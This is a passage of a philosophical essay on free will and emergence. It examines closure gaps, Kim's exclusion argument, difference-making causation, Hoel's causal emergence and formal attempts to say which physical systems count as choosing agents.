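An emergentist might also point out that nobody can obtain the detail needed for exact prediction. To predict the next 50 turns of the baker's map, an observer needs the first 50 binary digits of x, or about 15 decimal places, and one more binary digit for each further turn. No psychologist will ever measure a brain that precisely, so in practice the best theory of the agent is probabilistic.

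Sceptics reply that detail can matter even if nobody can measure it. *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?* uses the example of Buridan's ass, which stands midway between two packs of food. Described macroscopically, the ass could choose either, but one of its eyes may be tilted to one side, or some of its neurons may be in a state that favours one pack. According to the essay, determinism is meaningful only at the microscopic level, and anyone who considers only the macroscopic level will have the "illusion" of indeterminism.

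List and Pivato (2014), in *Emergent Chance*, argue that higher-level chance is not just ignorance, because we can distinguish the two at every level. For example, someone who does not know that the tea drinker slept badly is ignorant of an agent-level fact, and learning it would improve their prediction. Once they know every such fact, the remaining uncertainty is agent-level chance. This distinction is clear and useful, but under determinism the remaining uncertainty is exactly the closure gap. Both sides can agree on the size of the gap and still disagree about whether uncertainty that physical detail would remove can count as chance, which the definitions do not settle.

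The conflict disappears if physics is not deterministic. A level can then be both open and closed, as in the first chain, where even complete knowledge of the micro-state leaves the probability of acting at 0.3. *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (2025) denies that the universe is deterministic. It also rejects the common fallback that small-scale randomness averages out, leaving brains effectively deterministic. The paper argues that the averaging out of randomness in the solar system gives us no reason to assume the same happens in brains. An emergentist who relies on indeterminism gets a fully independent agent level, but faces the libertarian's problem with luck, because nothing at either level settles what the agent does.

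Agents also need some things to be predictable. Durham (2018), in *Emergent deterministic systems*, gives the example of choosing carrots for dinner, which is possible only if the carrots will not turn into a potato on reaching the plate. Durham shows how such reliability can arise from randomness, using two solids that exchange units of energy at random. With three oscillators in each solid and six units of energy to share, 100 of the 462 equally likely arrangements split the energy evenly, and 28 put all of it in the first solid. With thousands of oscillators, nearly all the arrangements are close to an even split. An agent therefore benefits when the results of each action are almost deterministic, even if its choice of action is open.

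A strong emergentist can instead reject the premise of supervenience. Carroll and Parola include a category called augmented emergence, in which the higher level has features that the micro-level theory lacks, so one micro-state might correspond to several higher-level states. The micro-state would then not fix the agent-level state, so the first step of the derivation would fail. List cannot use this answer, because he accepts supervenience.

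Compatibilists who accept the conditional analysis of "could" can accept a closed and deterministic agent level. They might even welcome it, since a person's beliefs and desires would then fully account for what she does. It conflicts only with the view that options must be open with the agent's psychology held fixed.

### Measuring the gap

Real systems will rarely be perfectly closed, so the practical question is how far they fall short. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) treats coarse-graining as a form of data compression and looks for a description that is accurate within a chosen tolerance. Recent work offers two ways to measure how far a system is from being closed, one based on the average case and the other on the worst case.

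The average measure is the closure gap. In *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, Rosas (2025) expresses it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predictions that use the micro-level past and predictions that use only the higher-level past. Rosas also explains why some levels have no gap. If swapping certain micro-states leaves all the transition probabilities unchanged, a description that ignores the difference between those states is closed. In the first version of the chain, micro-states 1 and 2 can be swapped in this way, but raising one probability to 0.6 breaks the symmetry.

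Rosas tested the idea on simulated Hopfield networks, a simple model of memory in which a network's activity settles into one of its stored patterns. Each network had 400 neurons and stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. A description might record how strongly the activity resembled each letter, but not the letter's orientation. Rosas used several descriptions based on symmetry to predict their own values 250 steps later. They did substantially better than randomly chosen descriptions of the same size, which usually left out micro-level detail relevant to the prediction.

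These networks show that a process resembling recall can be independent of individual neurons. They also fit the derivation. Their neurons normally update at random, so the level can be closed without determining which memory the network will retrieve. Without this randomness, the initial resemblances determine the result. However, the networks have symmetries because Rosas and colleagues stored every rotation and reflection of each letter. A brain may have no comparable symmetry between the ways of realising a desire for tea. The team also warns that the necessary calculations are difficult for large systems, so estimating the gap for a person's beliefs and desires is a long way off.

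A description can have a small gap and still be uninteresting. A description that assigns every micro-state to the same higher-level state is perfectly closed, and so is one that records only random noise. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) makes the related objection that a higher level can be consistent with its micro-level and still contribute nothing to how the system works.

*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* defines the worst-case measure, called the "closure defect", as the largest disagreement between the two calculations in Carroll and Parola's test for weak emergence, over all the starting points considered. In the second version of the chain, the best single estimate of the probability of acting is 0.45, which is wrong by 0.15 for each undecided micro-state.

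The average gap and the closure defect can give very different impressions. If only 1% of undecided systems are in micro-state 2, the average gap falls from 0.067 bits to about 0.003, but the closure defect is still at least 0.15. Someone studying a population could safely ignore such a rare micro-state, but it might matter when deciding whether to blame a particular person who was in it.

In a deterministic world, the defect for an open choice between two options cannot be small. Some of the micro-states compatible with the agent's history lead with certainty to tea and others to coffee, so any single probability is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the groups. But the definition also lets a modeller test probability distributions instead of individual micro-states. If we test only distributions that are spread evenly over either half of the baker's square, the law "left or right with equal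 probability" has no defect. An emergentist who considers only such distributions can therefore describe the agent level as exactly closed. Incompatibilists will object that a person making a choice is always in one particular micro-state.

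## Does a decision cause anything that the particles do not?

When the tea drinker decides on tea, her hand closes around a tin. A pattern of activity in her neurons also leads to that movement, and if physics is deterministic, the pattern and its physical surroundings are enough to cause it. List's condition of causal control requires her decision to make the difference to what she does. Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument is the best-known reason to think it can't.

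### Kim's exclusion argument

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation*, the problem was originally how an immaterial soul could move a material body. Most philosophers no longer believe in such souls, but they still disagree about whether a mental property, such as wanting tea, can affect what a body does. In simplified form, Kim's argument has three premises:

1. Physical closure: every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
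2. No double causing: apart from rare coincidences, an event with one sufficient cause has no other cause at the same time.
3. Distinctness: a mental state is not identical to the physical state that realises it.

Physical closure implies that the movement of the hand has a sufficient physical cause, presumably the neural pattern that realises the decision. (Physical closure is about causes, while information closure is about prediction.) Distinctness implies that the decision is not that pattern. Since the movement does not have two causes, the decision does not cause it. The same reasoning applies to every other movement, so decisions have no physical effects.

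Epiphenomenalists accept this conclusion. Reductionists avoid it by rejecting distinctness and identifying the decision with the neural pattern. This is hard to combine with multiple realisability, which allows the same decision to be a different pattern on another day. Kim raises this difficulty for other physicalists, arguing that anyone who accepts multiple realisability must either deny that mental types make a causal difference or identify them with physical types (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Mind and Multiple Realizability*). Strong emergentists and believers in souls reject physical closure.

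The remaining option is to reject the ban on double causing. In the usual example of double causing, two members of a firing squad hit the victim at once. Either bullet could have struck without the other, but the tea drinker's neural pattern could not have occurred without the decision it realises. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, therefore think the firing squad is a misleading comparison. They also deny that a sufficient condition for an event is always a cause of it.

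### Causes as difference-makers

List and Menzies understand a cause as something that makes a difference to its effect. C makes a difference to E if it meets two conditions:

Presence condition: in every relevantly similar situation where C is present, E is present.

Absence condition: in every relevantly similar situation where C is absent, E is absent.

Suppose a drug cures an illness at any dose of 150 mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking 150 mg. "A dose of at least 150 mg" meets both conditions. "A dose of exactly 150 mg" fails the absence condition, because a patient who took 200 mg would also recover. "A dose above 50 mg" fails the presence condition, because 100 mg would not be enough. A cause must therefore be just specific enough for its effect.

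The same test applies to intentions. Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach. A computer program used the neurons' firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many different sequences of firing give the same average rate, so many neural patterns can realise the intention to reach for a particular piece of fruit.

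Suppose a monkey has this intention, one exact pattern realises it, and the monkey reaches for the fruit. The monkey would not have reached without the intention. If that exact pattern had been absent, another would probably have realised the same intention, and the monkey would still have reached. The intention therefore meets both conditions, but the pattern fails the absence condition. On this account, the intention causes the action and the pattern does not, even though the pattern was sufficient for the action.

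List and Menzies prove that a higher-level cause excludes the state that realises it from being a cause if and only if the effect is insensitive to realisation, meaning that it could still have occurred if the higher-level cause had been realised slightly differently. If any small change to the neural pattern would have stopped the monkey, the intention and the pattern would both be causes. If the monkey made an unusual movement only when one particular pattern realised its intention, the pattern would cause the movement and the intention would not. So which level the causes are at depends on the system, and philosophers can't work it out from the concept of causation alone.

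Andersen's recordings fit the idea that reaching does not depend on the exact sequence of neural firing, but they do not test it. A direct test would change the sequence while keeping the average firing rate the same, then check whether the monkey still reached for the fruit.

Such a test is easier to imagine for the fork machine. Suppose it draws 0.5, so it turns left whenever the probability of left is above 0.5. That happens whenever turning right is worth less than turning left. With the draw held fixed, the difference-making cause of a left turn is that right is worth less than left. The fact that right is worth exactly 0.6 is too specific, and the exact arrangement of charges that stores 0.6 is more specific still.

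List uses the same account to answer Libet. People can still abort a movement after the readiness potential has begun, so the potential can be present without the movement and fails the presence condition. List regards it as part of the mechanism that carries out the action.

### Objections to the difference-making account

Kim would reply that the relevant kind of causation is stronger than difference-making, because the cause must generate or produce its effect. List and Menzies object that he never explains what production is. One proposal is that C produces E if E would follow from C under a wide range of background conditions. But by that definition, a man who takes a contraceptive pill produces his own failure to become pregnant, even though he could not have become pregnant anyway.

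This counterexample defeats only one account of production, and Kim could look for another, perhaps involving the transfer of energy. However, it is unclear whether fundamental physics supplies a suitable one. The physicist Carlo Rovelli, following Bertrand Russell, holds that fundamental physics contains regularities but no causes. If that is right, the particles do not produce the movement in Kim's sense either, and physical closure must be restated before it can exclude anything.

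Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, accepts the idea of difference-making but objects to the two conditions. His example is a pigeon that pecks only at red things. Scientists put a crimson disc and a blue disc in a box and happen to draw the crimson one, and the pigeon pecks. If the disc had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and the pigeon would not have pecked. "The disc is crimson" so meets the absence condition, although any other shade of red would also have made the pigeon peck. A neural pattern could likewise count as a cause just because the nearest alternative to it happened to realise a different intention.

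The other objection is that the verdicts depend on which situations count as relevantly similar. When someone waves for a taxi, even her general intention to wave meets the presence condition if the range of situations is very narrow. If the range is wide enough to include moments when a friend distracts her, even her intention to wave for a taxi doesn't meet the condition. Jäger argues that List and Menzies give no principled way to set the range.

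On his own account, a cause must be both "required" and "enough". Roughly, a cause is required if nothing less specific would have brought about the effect in its absence, and enough if the effect did not depend on anything more specific. A neural pattern is not required, because the intention would have brought about the effect without it. An event and its realiser therefore cannot both be causes, which is consistent with Kim's exclusion principle. But Kim's conclusion does not follow, because some physical events then have a mental cause and no microphysical one. The drawback is that causes become long conjunctions, since the pigeon's peck also requires that the pigeon can move and that there is enough light.

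Other philosophers require less for causation. Kroedel (2019), in *Mental Causation by Counterfactual Dependence*, holds that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Decisions easily meet this condition for having physical effects, but Kroedel acknowledges that it also admits some higher-level causes that look problematic.

Difference-making is also hard to reconcile with List's view of alternative possibilities. He wants both tea and coffee to be open to the tea drinker given her whole psychological state before the choice. But if some similar situations with the same psychological state lead to coffee, that state fails the presence condition and does not cause her to choose tea. Once she intends to have tea, that intention can cause her hand to move, but it is harder to say that her reasons caused the intention. List could say that they raise the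 probability of choosing tea, but List and Menzies set probabilistic causation aside, and their result about exclusion would have to be extended to cover it.

Showing that decisions cause actions would not show that the will is free. In *Can Physics Make Us Free?*, Pernu (2017) separates whether the will is effective from whether it is free, and points out that incompatibilists do not dispute that people act on conscious decisions. He also considers whether difference-making could answer the consequence argument. The initial conditions of the universe and the laws of nature are sufficient for every action, but most of their detail makes no difference to, say, whether one person greets another. On this account, they are therefore "grounds for everything, but causes for nothing". An incompatibilist can accept this and still object that the tea drinker has no control over the conditions that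 guarantee what she will do, even if they are not causes.

### Hoel's causal emergence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a bolder claim, that a higher level can have more causal power than the level beneath it. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, measures this power with effective information. An experimenter sets a system to each of its states equally often and observes what it does next. Effective information is the mutual information between the state the experimenter chose and the state that followed:

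EI = H(next state) − H(next state | chosen state)

A light switch with two positions has an effective information of 1 bit. A dial with 256 settings, each giving a different brightness, has 8 bits.

Hoel's main example has eight states. Each of the first seven leads to any of those seven with probability 1/7, and the eighth always leads back to itself. If the experimenter chooses each state equally often, all eight are equally likely to come next, so the uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Learning which state was chosen reduces that uncertainty to log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits if it was one of the seven, and to zero if it was the eighth.

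EI = 3 − (7/8 × 2.81) ≈ 0.54 bits

Merging the seven states into one gives a description with two states, each of which always leads back to itself, so its effective information is 1 bit. Hoel calls this increase causal emergence. If the seven states were neural patterns that all realised one intention, the intention would have more causal power by this measure than the exact pattern.

He compares the higher level to an error-correcting code. A code uses fewer distinct signals than a noisy channel allows, but those signals arrive reliably. The two-state description similarly leaves out distinctions that make no reliable difference to what happens next.

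The comparison also changes the experiment. An experimenter who chooses equally between two merged states will pick the eighth state half the time, compared with one time in eight before. Calculating the information for both descriptions under both sets of choices separates the two effects:

| How the experimenter chooses | Eight-state description | Two-state description |
|---|---|---|
| Equally among the eight states | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
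| Equally between the two merged states | 1 bit | 1 bit |

With the same interventions, the two descriptions carry the same information. The increase from 0.54 to 1 comes entirely from changing the interventions. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) reports a related criticism by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that mutual information is no higher at the macro-scale when states are weighted by how often they actually occur. The paper replies that mutual information is not traditionally a measure of causation, and that other measures do show the effect.

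Hoel's reason for changing the interventions is that someone testing a light switch would try "on" and "off" equally often, rather than weight each position by the number of atomic arrangements that realise it. This is a sensible way to study a switch, but it only supports a claim about which experiments are informative at each level. It does not give the two-state description any causal power that the eight-state description lacks.

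According to the survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), the philosopher Joe Dewhurst similarly regards Hoel's theory as a claim about explanation rather than about new causal powers. The survey adds that the theory requires knowing both the micro-level dynamics and the right coarse-graining, and researchers rarely know both. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* describes a later correction that also requires the higher-level state to predict the micro-state to some chosen accuracy. The two-state description predicts the micro-state poorly, because knowing that the system is in the merged group leaves 2.81 bits of uncertainty about which of the seven states it is in.

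### Version 2.0 and reversible physics

*Causal Emergence 2.0*, which Hoel published in 2025, replaces effective information with a score built from two quantities. Determinism is high when each state has a predictable successor. Specificity is high when different states lead to different successors. Both range from 0 to 1, and the score is:

CP = determinism + specificity − 1

The eight-state description has a determinism of 0.18 and a specificity of 1, so its score is 0.18. The two-state description scores 1. The new version also detects cases that the old one missed. If eight states form two groups of four, and the system moves at random within its current group, effective information is 1 bit at both levels, but the new score rises from 0.33 to 1 when each group becomes a single state.

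The earlier theory assigned causal power only to the level with the most effective information. Version 2.0 credits each level with what it adds, so a decision and the neurons could both contribute. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the method to every possible coarse-graining. A system with eight states has 4,140 of them. A coarse-graining gets credit only if it scores higher than every finer description it can be built from, and most do not. In one system with six states, the micro-level scored 0.63, a typical grouping (such as three pairs) scored 0.13, and a well-chosen grouping scored 0.84.

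Hoel argues that version 2.0 no longer depends on how the experimenter chooses interventions, because the score can rise even with observed frequencies. In the eight-state example, the score does rise, from 0.18 to 0.54, even if the experimenter chooses equally among all eight states. But the score measures how efficiently a description uses its states. It is the mutual information divided by the most the description could carry, which is 3 bits for eight states and 1 bit for two. Both descriptions carry 0.54 bits, so the coarser one scores higher here only because its maximum is lower.

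The theory has a limit that matters for free will. *Causal Emergence 2.0* acknowledges that causal emergence vanishes if the micro-level is both deterministic (every micro-state has exactly one successor) and reversible (no two micro-states share a successor). The micro-level then already has the maximum score of 1, so no higher level can add anything. Determinism alone does not eliminate causal emergence. Hoel describes a deterministic network of six logic gates in which effective information rises from 2.43 to 3 bits, because many of its micro-states lead to the same successor.

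The deterministic machine with eight micro-states that illustrated agential possibility is reversible in this way, so its micro-level scores 1. The agent-level description, with the states "fork", "left" and "right", scores only 0.58 because "fork" can lead to either turn, which is also why both turns are agentially possible. Many physicists think that, under the fundamental laws, the present state of the world determines its past as well as its future. If they are right, a complete micro-level description of the world leaves no room for causal emergence.

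Hoel replies that such a description would have to cover the whole universe. Nobody could then intervene from outside, so on his view causation would not apply. Models of brains cover only part of the universe, and the surroundings they leave out make the brains' micro-states less predictable. He also considers it an open question whether physics has the troublesome property.

The reply is reasonable as a defence of causal emergence in neuroscience. But if physics is deterministic and reversible, a brain's causal emergence depends on what the model leaves out, and would shrink as the model included more of the brain's surroundings. Causal emergence is therefore poor support for the claim that decisions have causal power that physics lacks. The difference-making account avoids this weakness because, even under reversible laws, many micro-states can realise one intention and lead to the same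 action, so the intention can still meet both conditions.

### Downward causation

Some scientists hold that higher levels act on lower ones. In *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain*, Ellis (2020) agrees that the basic laws of physics never change, and that over a short enough time the micro-state determines what happens next. Over longer periods, he argues, higher-level events alter the constraints within which the particles move. When someone learns something, for example, the connections between her neurons change, and electrical signals then take different routes. New information also arrives constantly, so he argues that the earlier state of the brain does not determine its later states.

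Ellis prints an exchange with Rovelli, who rejects this conclusion. Rovelli imagines two planets where people play chess by slightly different rules. On one of them, players can castle after moving the king. The rules affect which moves people make and therefore where particles go. But the rules can differ only if the players have different memories, and so different connections in their brains, which means the micro-state already includes what Ellis calls the context.

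Rovelli's argument is stronger. If physics determines each short step, it also determines any changes in constraints during those steps. The arrival of new information shows that a brain's micro-state alone does not determine what the brain does next, but Rovelli had already included the surroundings. Ellis objects that physics must account for individual events as well as statistics. Indeterministic laws do leave individual events open. But a higher-level cause that systematically favoured one outcome would change the probabilities that physics gives, and Ellis does not want to alter physics.

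Rovelli accepts that smoking causes cancer, in the sense that micro-states with smoking tend to evolve into micro-states with cancer, while otherwise similar micro-states without smoking do not. A decision can cause an action in the same sense, without adding anything to the microphysics.

Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, a thesis written under the geneticist Kevin Mitchell, defends a broader view of causation in the brain that includes causes that extend over time, large-scale causes, and causes that work through meaning. Potter argues that behaviour depends mainly on what brain activity means to the organism, and only incidentally on the physical details that realise that meaning. For example, someone who learns that the milk is off takes her tea black whether she read it in a note or heard it from a flatmate, even though the news reached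 her as light in one case and sound in the other.

The milk example meets the conditions for difference-making, since a different message would have changed the behaviour and a different medium would not have. It supports higher-level causes without requiring the particles to do anything that physics would not predict. Potter also thinks agents themselves can be causes, and sets out eight criteria for when this is true of a natural system. He rejects determinism too, but cases like the milk example do not depend on that.

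### The intrinsic-powers view

In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) reverse Kim's conclusion, arguing that a person, not her neurons, causes her willed actions. Their argument relies on integrated information theory, whose proponents start from features of conscious experience that they consider undeniable and ask what a physical system needs in order to have them.

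In this theory, something exists physically if it has cause–effect power, the ability to affect other things and be affected by them. A conscious system must, as a whole, have this power over itself. Its integrated information measures how much of that power is lost when the system is divided into parts at its weakest point. Where candidate systems overlap, only the one with the most integrated information exists in its own right. For a conscious person, this might be a large set of neurons in the cortex. According to the theory, the whole exists for itself and its individual neurons do not, and only what exists can cause anything, so the whole causes the action.

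The view gives decisions a much larger role than difference-making does, but it depends on a disputed theory of consciousness. Even *Causal Emergence 2.0*, whose author once worked on the theory, describes the rule that only the maximum counts as perhaps the theory's most controversial part. The view is also hard to reconcile with ordinary experiments. Researchers can change what an animal does by stimulating particular neurons, which normally counts as good evidence that those neurons cause behaviour. Tononi and colleagues distinguish intrinsic causes from extrinsic ones, so they can accept the experimental results, but they must deny that these results identify what causes a willed action.

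They also hold that a computer simulating a person's brain "would not genuinely exist nor cause". In the theory, what a system causes depends on how its physical parts affect one another, and two machines can run the same program on parts that are connected very differently. A program could therefore go through every step of someone's deliberation without its decisions causing anything.

Raising the value of turning right far enough changes most of the fork machine's turns, while moving the program to another chip changes none. By the difference-making test that List and Menzies apply to the monkey, the machine's comparison of values causes its turn. Tononi and colleagues would attribute the turn to the circuits instead. They base this on a claim about what exists, which no experiment on the machine's behaviour could support or refute.

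## Which physical systems count as agents that choose?

By List and Menzies's test, the fork machine's comparison of values causes its turn. But List's conditions for free will also require intentional agency, so the machine's stored numbers would have to amount to something like beliefs and desires. Most people attribute beliefs and desires to the tea drinker but not to her kettle. A criterion for agency has to distinguish the two, and most attempts to state one exactly have counted far more systems as agents than anyone intended.

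### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. In the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. In the design stance, we assume it will work as its designer intended, as we do with an alarm clock. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it should believe and want in its situation, then predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants. In a passage List quotes, Dennett counts anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" as an intentional system.

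A rock on a hillside fails this test. Something that wanted to reach the bottom would go around a wall, but the rock stops when it hits one. A thermostat does better. If we assume it "wants" the room at 20° and "believes" the room is at 18°, we correctly predict that it will turn on the heating. However, the rule "on below 20°, otherwise off" gives the same prediction more simply.

A bacterium that swims towards food is a weak candidate for an agent that chooses. Hills's rule that it turns in a random direction when conditions get worse predicts where it will go, and that it will gather around a useless chemical that triggers the same receptors as food. A chess program is a much better candidate. There are more than 10⁴⁰ legal positions, so nobody could list its reply to each one, and tracing its circuits would take far too long. Yet anyone who knows the rules and assumes that the program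 is trying to win can predict that it will usually take an undefended queen.

Dennett answered the worry that agency depends on the observer by arguing that some patterns are real, in the sense that they allow a description much shorter than a full list of the data. Suppose a record shows whether a thermostat had the heating on at each of 1,000 moments. Listing these states takes 1,000 bits. A rule that predicts them might take 100 bits, and if it fails 10 times, identifying the exceptions takes about 80 more, so the pattern is real despite the errors. But this rule doesn't involve beliefs or wants, so finding a real pattern in a system's behaviour is not enough to show that the system is an agent.

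### Reading beliefs into a machine

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) replace Dennett's question about useful prediction with one about consistency. They assume we already know how a machine works inside, then ask whether we can assign meanings to its internal states so that it appears to update beliefs and act on them rationally.

A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem like the one at the fork, except that the agent cannot see the true state and has to infer it from signals. A machine can be read as solving such a problem if it meets three conditions:

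1. Each internal state m corresponds to a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states of the problem.
2. When a signal moves the machine from m to m′, the belief for m′ is the one that Bayes' rule gives, starting from the belief for m and taking account of the machine's action and the signal.
3. The machine's output in state m is an optimal action for anyone with the corresponding belief.

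Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a machine together with a problem it can be interpreted as solving, so the machine alone is not an agent.

Their example uses a problem from the 1970s by Edward Sondik. The machine stores a number m between 0 and 1. It outputs 2 if m is at least 0.1188, and otherwise it outputs 1. After an output of 2, it updates its number like this:

If the signal is 1: m′ = 9/5 − 72/(5m + 60)

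If the signal is 2: m′ = 12/(40 − 5m) − 1/5

Suppose it starts at 0.5 and receives signal 2 twice. Its number falls to 0.12 and then to 0.105, so its output changes from 2 to 1. These formulas mention no beliefs, but we can read m as the probability that a hidden state is A rather than B. In Sondik's problem, after an output of 2, A stays A with probability 0.5 and B becomes A with probability 0.4. Signal 2 then has a probability of 0.1 in A and 0.6 in B. Someone who began with even odds would expect A with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45. After seeing signal 2, Bayes' rule would give:

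(0.45 × 0.1) / (0.45 × 0.1 + 0.55 × 0.6) = 0.045 / 0.375 = 0.12

This is the machine's new number, and the match holds for every m and both signals. Biehl and Virgo rely on Sondik's proof that 0.1188 is the best point at which to switch outputs. (The direction of the switch makes sense only if the payoffs in their table are costs, although the table labels them as rewards.)

The hidden state does not have to exist. If someone produced the signals by tossing a coin, the machine would go through the same steps, and we could still interpret it as a rational agent with false beliefs. The machine also never receives the rewards, which are part of that interpretation. But the definition is very strict in requiring exact Bayesian updating. People update their beliefs only roughly, so they would probably not qualify.

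A machine can also be interpreted in several ways. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) describes a machine that counts two kinds of observation, which we can treat as heads and tails. Suppose it has counted seven heads and three tails. If we interpret it as starting with no idea of the coin's bias, it gives the next toss a 67% chance of heads. If we interpret it as knowing that the coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, it gives heads a 57% chance. Both interpretations are consistent with everything the machine does internally.

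However, Virgo and colleagues show that a finite machine can have a non-trivial reading only if some of its transitions are impossible. If noise could take the machine from any state to any other, whatever signal it received, its states could not track anything.

### The threat of triviality

Goals are harder to constrain than beliefs. If every reward at the fork were zero, turning left or right would be worth zero, so every policy would be optimal. Every policy is also optimal in a task that never ends if the reward is constant. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount of 0.8, for example, every policy is worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. We can therefore describe any system as perfectly rational by attributing to it a goal that its actions cannot affect.

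The problem remains even if constant rewards are ruled out. For any deterministic machine, we can define a decision problem whose hidden state is a copy of the machine's internal state, with a reward of 1 for whatever the machine does in that state and 0 for anything else. The beliefs attributed to the machine are always correct because the copy changes exactly as the machine does, and only the machine's actual behaviour is optimal. A rock described as a deterministic machine therefore satisfies Biehl and Virgo's definition, with the attributed goal of doing exactly what it does.

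*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) defines rationality using only a system's behaviour. An observer imagines the system in an environment that sometimes produces a success signal, which the system cannot see. The system counts as rational if its behaviour maximises the probability of at least one success. The paper proves that every system can be interpreted as rational in this way, though the interpretation may be trivial, and that a behaviour is the only optimal one for some environment if and only if it is deterministic.

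Random behaviour fails because it is a mixture of deterministic policies, and a mixture can be optimal only if each policy in it is equally good. For example, the fork machine goes left with probability 0.88. If left is more likely to lead to success, it should always go left, and if the two are equally likely, any other probability would do as well as 0.88. A rational agent in this framework can therefore take either drink only if her beliefs and goals favour neither, which makes it even harder for List to explain how the tea drinker's reasons could settle her choice while leaving both drinks open.

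Limited memory provides an exception. Suppose a driver needs the second of two identical exits and cannot remember whether she has already passed the first. If she leaves at each exit with probability q, she succeeds with probability (1 − q)q. She has no chance if she always leaves or never leaves. The best she can do is toss a coin at each exit, which gives her a 25% chance. McGregor and colleagues discuss a version of this problem and think that limits on cognition may help identify which readings are worth using.

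Their framework also shows how hard it is to separate beliefs from goals. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an agent has already succeeded. If it has, it is now in room X, where action A would bring another success. Otherwise it is in room Y, where it needs action B to succeed. It cannot tell the rooms apart. Only the first success counts, so it should choose B. An observer who saw only this choice might conclude that the agent was certain it was in room Y, when it did not care what happened in room X.

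McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework lacks a crucial part of Dennett's view, that the intentional stance is more productive for some systems than for others. Their theorem shows that a consistent attribution always exists, but it doesn't show that the attribution is useful, which is Dennett's criterion.

### Can physics identify the agents?

Active inference offers another approach, which starts from physical assumptions. Da Costa and colleagues divide the world into an agent and its surroundings, s. They divide the agent's own states into those it observes, o, and those it controls, a. Since people are large enough to obey classical mechanics, the derivation treats them as "precise agents", which respond deterministically to their surroundings. A sufficiently detailed account of s therefore fixes both o and a. If every probability is conditional on the past, the rules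 of probability then give:

P(s, o) = P(s, o, a) = P(a) × P(s, o | a) = P(a) × P(s | a)

−log P(a) = log P(s | a) − log P(s, o)

The expected free energy is the average of the right-hand side over what would follow from a, where P(s, o) represents the agent's preferences. The most probable course of action is the one with the lowest expected free energy.

The mathematics is sound, but it does not distinguish agents from other systems. If s includes the slope, the wind and everything else that acts on a rock, and a is the rock's motion, then s determines a and the equation holds. The rock "prefers" whatever is likely to happen to it. Da Costa and colleagues can exclude the rock because they define a as the states that the agent has agency over. That definition already assumes the distinction, so the distinction cannot be derived from it.

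### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no criterion can identify agents without prior choices about how to look at a system. They start from a common definition, on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these conditions depends on a "reference frame":

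- **Boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we might count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. With a learning program, we might draw the boundary to include or exclude its random number generator.
- **Source of action.** A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does not seem to be the source of its movement, while a bird flapping its wings does. Formal methods for detecting such sources can give different answers depending on which variables we include in the causal model.
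- **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°. A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
- **Adaptation.** A machine that turns left when a light is red and right when it is green adapts to the light. But it always follows the same rule, so on another standard it never adapts.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on the frame, and that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a proof and a precise definition of a frame to future work.

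Of the four kinds of dependence, dependence on goals is the most serious, because the rock's silly goal fits its behaviour as well as a sensible goal fits a person's. The choice of boundary mostly determines which system we are talking about. We can resolve the dispute over adaptation by using separate terms, such as "responds" and "learns", since the machine clearly responds but does not learn.

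### Ruling out trivial agents

One remedy is to prefer the goal that gives the shortest complete account of the behaviour. The goal "do whatever this machine does" is useless by this standard, because stating it requires a full description of the machine. A goal that values every outcome equally is short but predicts nothing, so we would still have to list all the behaviour. The goal "win at chess" does better because it is short and predicts much of what a chess program does.

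Simplicity is a less reliable guide to which goal a system has. A machine that values left at 1.0 and right at 0.6, and always takes the option it values more, goes left. So does a machine that values left at −1.0 and right at −0.6 but always takes the option it values less. The two descriptions are almost equally short and predict the same behaviour, but they attribute opposite goals. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann raised this problem in 2018. Dennett's method avoids it by assuming that agents are rational, but this makes irrational agents harder to recognise.

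Another remedy is to ask what the system would do if its actions had different consequences. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, define an agent as a part of a causal model that responds rationally to some goal, whatever the rest of the model is like. They call it non-trivial if its policy would differ between at least two versions of the rest of the model. A greedy planner at the fork passes this test because it switches from left to right once the reward behind the door rises above 2.5. The rock fails because it would roll even if there were a crusher at the bottom.

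This definition still allows trivial goals. A device whose behaviour changed for no good reason would also pass if we gave it a constant goal, because every response would then be a best response. The test works better if the goal must sometimes favour one action over another.

A thermostat fails the improved test if we consider only the device. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But engineers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. Biehl and Virgo mention a rival definition of agency that takes into account how a system came to exist. If we include the engineers' design process, the thermostat's policy does depend on its consequences, and so does the bacterium's if we include evolution.

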